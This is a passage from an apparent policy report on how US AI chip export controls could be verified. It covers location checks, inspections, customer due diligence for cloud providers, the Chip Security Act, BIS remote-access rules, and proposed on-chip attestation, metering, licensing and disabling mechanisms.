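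The earlier IAPS paper was more optimistic. It found that a software-only system was feasible on chips in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It suggested that chip companies start with the chips at highest risk of diversion, and that regulators combine the checks with a central chip registry. It also suggested that better tracking could reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries. The two groups agree on the basic method, and may disagree about cost partly because they are costing systems of different scope. Software that times a reply is cheap, but recording where every exported chip should be and investigating each discrepancy requires staff for as long as the system runs.

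### Inspections

Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. A missed or suspicious ping doesn't meet that standard on its own, but an inspector's discovery of an empty rack comes much closer.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a site's chips were missing, 60 serial numbers drawn at random from the sales record would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The expensive part is getting a qualified person into a building in another country, with the owner's and the government's permission. Avellar therefore recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

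BIS already checks some exported goods overseas, and combines these checks with trade data, intelligence and tips from industry. Avellar writes that the bureau has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the 2027 financial year would fully fix these problems. Private auditors could do some of the work, but the US has no system for accrediting them.

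Avellar and CSET disagree about video. Avellar would let an auditor direct a live video tour of a site as a cheaper alternative to a visit, but warns that the owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. CSET rules out video as insecure. CSET has the better case if the video is meant to prove where a chip is, because convincing fakes are getting easier to make. However, Avellar mainly suggests a more modest use, in which delay-based checks come first and an anomaly triggers a video or on-site inspection.

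An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill in Congress for listing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training and says the piece isn't deeply researched, but the point about notice is sound, and nuclear inspectors already make unannounced visits for the same reason.

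### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While researchers and legislators debated location verification, Nvidia built its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a free service for customers to monitor their own data-centre chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that it shows a customer's chips around the world, monitors their health, and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. Nvidia now also presents it as a way to verify the location and identity of its products for export compliance.

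Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the total, since chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

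The requirement should extend monitoring to many more chips, particularly in Southeast Asia, where many suspected diversion routes run. It could expose a provider that bought 5,000 chips and had only 3,000 reporting. But it applies to one type of customer, while smuggled chips may also pass through distributors and resellers. It also leaves monitoring with the company that profits from the sales, whereas CSET would have an independent body run the servers. And the 100,000 chips Nvidia cites belong to customers who were free to decline the tool, so their participation is little evidence of how it would perform against an owner who wanted to deceive it.

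The announcement weakens one objection to compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the proposed measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

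Foster, who has an interest in the bill, was describing private conversations and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to run a tool for verifying location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be infeasible. Tech Policy Press makes the broader claim that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" because chips sit inside servers in opaque and layered infrastructure. A ping-based check avoids part of this difficulty because the chip itself responds. The association's word "untested" is still fair, because no published trial has shown how often a location system detects chips that a smuggler is trying to hide, or how often it raises false alarms.

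### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include export certificates, authentication software or periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

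Later drafts gave the government and industry more time and more discretion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, and Rehman compares its deadlines with those of the original. On 28 June Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. The full text is in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

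| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Duty to report problems to BIS | Required | Required | Left to the Commerce Secretary |
| Deadline for a review of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

The March text called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a prohibited country, whereas the June text calls for a rule that "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could run a location check, get no answer and not tell BIS. The June text does give the Commerce Secretary separate powers to verify the location of exported chips, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information needed to keep that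 record. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty.

The House text of the defence bill, Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They reported that the House could vote as soon as that week. The requirements were not yet law, because the bill still had to pass both chambers of Congress and go to the president.

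Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to what the requirement would involve, although negotiators may have changed its details for the December text. It allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has approval to keep the chips;
- periodic assurances from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
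- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill's second option, "attestation", relies on a statement from a company rather than one generated by the chip. An American firm that chose it would also have to certify that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This is less independent than either method that CSET found acceptable, because the owner vouches for itself. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the system's strength would depend heavily on the Commerce Department's rules.

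Under the June text, the Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and one year to issue final ones. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. The review of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and the Secretary would then have up to two years, until the end of 2030, to require them.

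The amendment also limits what the government could demand. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location feature that needs physical changes to hardware. Delay-based verification could fit within these limits, since IAPS concluded that software alone would be enough, and Avellar notes that the method can use chips' existing signing functions. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the Secretary could waive the requirements if several grounds applied together, including an undue burden on American competitiveness.

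Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The requirement would apply when someone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre would therefore appear to need no mechanism until someone re-exported or transferred it, although the Secretary could still try to verify its location.

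## Can a provider establish who is using its chips?

A company that rents out AI chips can usually establish who signed the contract and who pays the bill. It can also find out who owns the customer, though less reliably. Documents alone cannot show who uses the chips or what for. US export law has nevertheless depended on such checks since 19 November 2026, when it began to require a licence from anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers need the licence even if every chip is where its owner says it is.

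### Renting instead of buying

The United States built its chip controls around shipments, but a customer can use a rented chip over the internet without anyone moving it. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore still rent them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

This gap came from an old interpretation of the law. In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly reasoned that no export took place if a foreign user ran software on an American server but couldn't download it.

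Chinese companies used the gap. One of them, INF Tech, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data-centre services firm Introl.

### The know-your-customer proposal

Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious ones, a duty known as know-your-customer, or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers and adjust it as AI changed. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers.

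Their main argument for regulating rental is that it gives a government finer control than regulating sales. An exporter can't easily get back a chip it has sold, but a provider can limit how much capacity a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would protect AI models from theft, verify what customers tell regulators about their work, and act against those who break the rules. The paper points out that providers already hold much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. For example, a bill for 1,000 H100s over 30 days shows that the customer used at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 10^15 operations per second from each chip. Heim and colleagues also think providers could tell training from inference using data they already collect, though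 this is technically harder than identifying the customer.

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. It would have required American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify each customer's ultimate owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

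BIS had not finalised its proposed rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, in January 2025. The identity checks could still have gone ahead because they rested on a separate order from 2021. But the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in early 2026 that BIS had so far issued only a policy statement on chip rental by Chinese AI developers. Under that statement, a company needed a licence to export chips if it knew that a cloud customer would use them for the kind of AI training BIS was trying to restrict.

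### The AI Diffusion Rule

Meanwhile, the Biden administration had tried to limit where the chips went. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and put new controls on the most advanced closed AI models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Fewer chips in third countries would have left fewer for Chinese companies to rent there.

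The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Chips perform short operations faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length puts both on a common scale. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. One exception in the rule had a limit of 26.9 million TPP, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the same as an H100.

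The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some had restated earlier BIS guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

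A 2026 dispute over foreign subsidiaries showed how much ownership tests matter. On 31 May BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences before then, but that Trump officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

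### Customer checks for chips sold to China

In January 2026 BIS made customer checks a condition for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). It now reviews licence applications case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review because it has the same TPP as the H100 and its memory, though faster, is still within the limit.

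The exporter must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and pass it to BIS. It must also list the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will keep out military users and other prohibited parties. The buyer must not transfer models trained on the chips to users the application didn't disclose, or without BIS's authorisation.

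Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, sees these conditions as part of a year-long trend towards requiring exporters to do more customer checks. But the conditions are hard to enforce because they concern what a Chinese company does in China after the chips arrive, and most of the exporter's evidence comes from that company.

The January rule is much stricter about the chips than about their remote users. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chips' performance, usually by testing a sample that it chooses itself. The rule doesn't require an outsider to check the list of remote users. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of what exporters certify, using any method it considers appropriate. But it expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and only 28.3 more hours of paperwork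 for applicants, or about 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to investigate a cloud company's customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses rental outside China. It follows a presidential order in replacing the earlier rules' term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but it concerns the same chips.

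A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre serving companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The requirement applies only if the data centre provides these companies with a significant volume of computing power, which the rule sets at more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case.

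Subsidiaries count too, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. If a company in Shenzhen owned a firm in Dubai, which owned a firm in Singapore, BIS would treat the Singapore firm as Chinese. BIS already applied this test to companies that bought chips, and the November rule extends it to companies that rent them.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by dividing capacity between buildings that work together, and a company with several sites may have to add up what Chinese customers use at all of them. The law firm suggests that such companies consider separating Chinese customers' computing from the rest.

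The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese AI company, whoever made the change would need a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule starts, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is stronger against a provider that needs more American chips to grow than against one that already has all the chips it wants.

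BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. The agency says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for a large part of their business.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS is also considering penalties, such as import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

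Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries, which is a wider search than finding the parent company's address. The duty applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States appears to fall outside the rule. The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered that customer.

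### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips that fit under the limit depends on the model:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip.

For the H100 this gives roughly 760. The table repeats the calculation for two newer chips, using Nvidia's and AMD's published speeds. It leaves out the higher speeds both companies advertise for data containing many zeros, because TPP does not count them.

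| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia each had the B200's TPP, their combined TPP was about 83 million, nearly seven times the new limit. A similar arrangement today would need a licence.

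A threshold of 760 H100s is low by the standards of the largest AI projects. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need about 380 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 would need 29 days. Executive Order 14110 asked companies to report only clusters more than 100 times as powerful. But 760 H100s are enough to train smaller models, adapt existing ones or serve many users. The rule doesn't distinguish between training and inference.

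A low limit makes outside detection harder. By Epoch AI's figures, 760 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 1.1 megawatts, well below the size that satellite searches can reliably find. The chips could also be a few rows of racks in a much larger building. Checking compliance therefore depends on the provider's own records.

How those records are added up also matters. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site, each uses about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they use 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for companies to raise with BIS. A provider also can't see what a customer rents from other providers, so even perfect records at every provider would not show the customer's total unless someone combined them.

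### What a customer check establishes

A provider begins by checking company registrations, ownership charts, bank details and the customer's declarations. These should work well for a large public company such as Alibaba, whose ownership is widely known and whose auditors would notice a big contract. They are less reliable for a new private company with few employees and owners in several countries. Company registers differ in how much they disclose, and people can control a company through intermediaries.

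Even a prominent company's nationality can be hard to establish. Stan calls Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating, a Singapore company, while Johnson, writing on the same day, calls it Chinese. Journalists' descriptions have no legal force, but a provider renting chips to a company like this would have to decide which was right to know whether it needed a licence. The provider would also have fewer investigative powers than the officials who are still looking into the case.

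Banks have far more experience than computing providers in checking customers' identities, and are more closely supervised, yet some still fail badly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to US charges over its weak anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. KYC makes using a false identity riskier and more expensive, and it leaves records for investigators, but the banks' history gives little reason to expect it to catch every determined customer.

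The legal standard allows for some of this uncertainty. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. But if it asks sensible questions and a customer deceives it with convincing documents, the provider may not have broken the rule, and the customer would still have the computing power. An absence of violations would therefore show that providers had behaved reasonably, but wouldn't rule out that a restricted company had rented the chips.

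Resale also makes it harder to establish who is using the chips. If a provider rents 1,000 chips to a local cloud company that rents them to others, the provider has a contract only with that company. BIS tries to address this by covering both direct and indirect access, and computing supplied "to or for" a restricted company. The provider can require the reseller to identify the final customers, but must then rely on someone else's checks.

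To apply the exemption for recommender systems properly, a provider also has to know what the chips are doing, or trust the customer's account of it. A Chinese social media company might rent 2,000 H100s for its recommendations and then use half of them to train a chatbot.

Unlike an exporter, a provider keeps the chips, so if it discovers a false identity after three months, it can end the customer's access that day. But it cannot take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded, so early discovery matters most for training. A customer running a public chatbot on rented chips needs them every day, so ending its access would stop the service.

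### Objections and replies

Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate cloud customers in this way. Commenting on the January rule, Gibson Dunn argued that making a chip export depend on whether the exporter can assess and restrict users of a later service "approaches the boundary of BIS's mandate." BIS has power over exports of goods, software and technology, and it had said for years that cloud computing was none of these. The November rule relies even more heavily on such conditions.

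The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain the same chips directly. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule brings remote access further into line with the treatment of physical shipments. Legally, the rule still applies to the movement or changed use of a chip, which gives BIS a reasonable defence.

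Congress could settle whether BIS has power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl. The bill would give BIS that power explicitly, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote about it. The vote shows broad political support for the policy, but critics can also ask why Congress needed a new law if BIS already had the power.

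Providers that signed contracts under the old interpretation now have 90 days to obtain a licence that BIS may refuse. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers, and providers could point to BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014 to contest them. BIS issued the rule without consulting the public first and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. That leaves only about four weeks to correct mistakes before the deadline for existing services.

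Compliance will cost money, particularly for small providers without specialist lawyers. To limit this cost, Egan and Heim propose a threshold, so that most customers never face the full checks. The November limit fits that argument fairly well. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, and a provider can afford to investigate a customer of that size. But it must also screen smaller customers well enough to know which belong to the same parent company.

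The most common objection to unilateral controls is that customers will move to other providers. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign customer could have left an American cloud company for a foreign one that had no duty to check the customer's identity. Heim and colleagues accepted that such a scheme would need international cooperation to work well. The November rule reduces the problem because it applies according to the chips a provider uses, so a Malaysian or Emirati provider using Nvidia hardware faces the same licence requirement as an American provider operating abroad. Morrison Foerster adds that the provider can't escape the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value. The rule would not stop such a provider from serving Chinese customers with Huawei chips that fall outside US export controls.

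## What can the chip itself report, limit or refuse?

Leading AI chips can already prove their identity and show that they started with firmware approved by their maker. They can't yet report to an outsider how much computation they have done in a way that a hostile owner couldn't falsify, and they don't stop working when a government withholds permission. Researchers have published detailed designs for both functions, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes them among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes. If such designs worked, a verifier would rely less on what providers and their customers report.

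### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation involves three parties, which internet engineers call the attester, the verifier and the relying party, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains. For an export check, these might be the chip, a certified testing body and BIS. The process has four steps:

1. At the factory, the chip receives a secret key that stays inside it permanently, and the maker records the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signature, but not to produce one.
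2. When the chip starts up, it checks that the maker has signed its firmware, a procedure called secure boot. The system also measures the loaded software by calculating a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. When the verifier asks for a report, the chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.

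*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the chip generate its own key, because a key made elsewhere and copied in could leave a duplicate behind. It also points out that a secure signing unit will sign false data. If someone has tampered with the part of the chip that counts operations, the report will have a valid signature but the wrong count.

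Even an accurate report covers only what the hardware can measure. *Resourced Authority* (2026) notes that attestation can confirm which model ran and how much compute it used, but not whether the result was harmful.

### What current chips offer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud companies use TEEs to sell "confidential computing", in which a customer processes data on a rented machine without letting the provider read it. A TEE can also protect the software that prepares attestation reports.

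Intel, AMD and Arm all have trusted execution environments (TEEs) for general-purpose processors. Ansari considers Nvidia's version on the H100 more relevant because it is on the AI chip itself. The H100 has a key fused in at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that a TEE on the server's main processor can verify. Nvidia's product brief, quoted in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), also lists rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware.

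The basic technology is common. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that similar features stop unauthorised apps from running on iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised its data-centre chips. But these products mostly protect an owner or customer from somebody else, while a regulator would need protection against the owner, who can take the server apart. A RAND report from the same month, quoted by Ansari, says the features of the H100, a GPU that Nvidia sells for AI, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

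*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. Ansari repeated the limitation a year later but relied on the same report, so it may not apply to the newest chips. On chips with this limitation, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could support a claim about a test on one chip but not about a training run on 10,000.

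### Counting the work

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, data sent to other chips and power consumption. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can control and reset these counters, which makes them unsuitable as evidence against that user. On-chip metering would replace them with counters that the owner cannot reset, and the chip would sign the totals.

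With secure meters, a verifier would not have to guess a cluster's utilisation. An H100 running at 40% utilisation for a month would report about 10^21 FLOP, and the verifier could add up the reports from all the chips. The total would be complete only if every chip reported, so the verifier would still need to know how many chips the cluster contained. The total, like a chip count, wouldn't distinguish training from inference.

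A usable meter has to keep its count when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest count during a power failure.

The designers also have to choose what to count. Petrie prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can track them and they are a good proxy for time in use. They are a rougher guide to the amount of computing, since a chip waiting for data can go through cycles without doing much arithmetic. Counting several quantities would help reveal tampering, because the totals should be consistent.

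Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option. Ansari judges it the weakest option against a hostile owner but reasonable for domestic regulation, where providers mostly cooperate.

### Licences that run out

Metering could also help limit how much a chip is used. Under offline licensing, an AI chip would work only while it held an unused licence from a regulator. In Petrie's version, the licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles.

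When the chip starts up, it checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for that chip and has not been used before. It then records the licence number and begins to count down the cycles the licence allows. At zero it stops, and it refuses to compute unless it finds another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at an illustrative speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second.

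The chip does all this without contacting the regulator, which is why the scheme is called offline. The operator of a data centre with no internet connection could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences it sent back.

Offline licensing deals with a weakness of location checks, which leave the verifier to work out why a chip has not answered. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out, even if nobody found it. To keep using it, the smuggler would have to trick the regulator into issuing more licences or break the mechanism. However, an honest owner who applied late would also lose the use of the chip.

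One commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Another is Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie thinks this was probably harder than licensing because the chip had to recognise a particular workload. A variant of licensing from RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance instead of stopping it completely.

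Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. In the best case, Petrie thought, deployment could follow within a year. These estimates were rough, and Petrie made them without access to the chips' internal designs. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research.

To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip must keep a record that nobody can erase. Petrie suggests storing this record in the chip's spare one-time-writable memory, but there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and week-long licences would run out in less than two years. Month-long licences would last more than eight years, but a smuggler could then keep using a chip for up to a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. Owners could extend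 this time by stockpiling licences, so Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attested proof that an owner has used the old licences before they issue new ones.

### Limits on links between chips

Another approach would leave each chip working but restrict how many could work together. Large training runs depend on very fast links between chips, so limiting these links would hinder the biggest projects while allowing smaller ones.

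RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) examined offline licensing and the "fixed set" as ways to limit the use of US-designed chips, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. In a fixed set, chips communicate at full speed within an approved group and only slowly with anything outside it. BIS once asked for comments on a ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. That would be a severe restriction, since Nvidia advertises 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's fast links.

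O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Chips would identify each other before exchanging data, and the cap would rise only if a regulator authorised it. Repairs would be easier than in a fixed set of chips, which would need a secure way to accept a replacement for a broken one. One way to enforce the cap would be to encrypt all traffic between chips and control who receives the keys. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the rest of the server, but would probably need more for its fast links to other chips.

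*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes requiring fixed sets and limits on data transfer for some exports, with extra time to comply because some of these mechanisms need years of research. Ansari, however, rates on-chip limits as speculative. Developers are learning to train models over slower connections, and nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without harming legitimate scientific computing.

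### Disabling a chip remotely

An authority could disable a chip by sending it a command or by declining to renew its licence. Most published designs use licences, because an owner can block a command by disconnecting the chip, while a licence expires whether or not the chip is connected.

Petrie's firmware design would leave a few critical points for an attacker to concentrate on. A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread the checks across thousands of small security blocks. Each block would control an essential part of the chip and shut it down if authorisation lapsed. Ansari reports that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need more transistors than this, because defences against physical attack take up extra space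 and power, as experience with smart cards and payment terminals shows.

Remote disabling could enforce export rules directly, for example by shutting down a chip that fails a location check, but it is the function other countries are most likely to reject. Ansari argues that the main obstacle is political, since few governments would accept a foreign government being able to turn off their data centres. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch.

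### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues combine most of these functions in a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler computer called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

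The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, for instance that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the work. They could also verify a chip's approximate location or ensure that a model ran only on approved devices with its safeguards in place.

The design is flexible because its rules are software. The owner could use it only to prove claims, or the guarantee processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the owner to a group of governments. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the processor could stop the chip if nobody had installed an update for, say, three months.

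*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers options ranging from software changes and retrofits to new hardware, some of which could be ready sooner than others. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect high physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's data passes through another processor. Even a perfect FlexHEG couldn't identify misuse that depends on intent. For example, a search for software vulnerabilities could involve the same computation whether someone wanted to repair a system or attack it.

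### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research, or speculative, and gives several more than one grade. Many of the deployable ones, such as billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls, are outside the chip. Attestation built on commercial TEEs is near-term, but a version that could withstand a hostile state still needs research. Secure metering, FlexHEG and off-switches also need research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature.

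The table uses evidence from Ansari and from O'Gara and colleagues to separate products on sale from proposals. The middle column lists technology developed for other purposes, which is the closest thing to prototypes.

| Function | On sale in AI chips | Built for another purpose | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Identity and firmware reports | | Reports that withstand attacks by a state |
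| Metering | Counters that users can reset | | Secure counters with signed totals |
| Licensing | | Intel's paid licences for chip functions | Licences that regulators issue for AI chips |
| Link limits | Fast links within a group | | Enforced limits outside the group |
| Remote disabling | | | Thousands of embedded off-switches |
| FlexHEG | | Security modules that erase their keys after tampering | The combined device |

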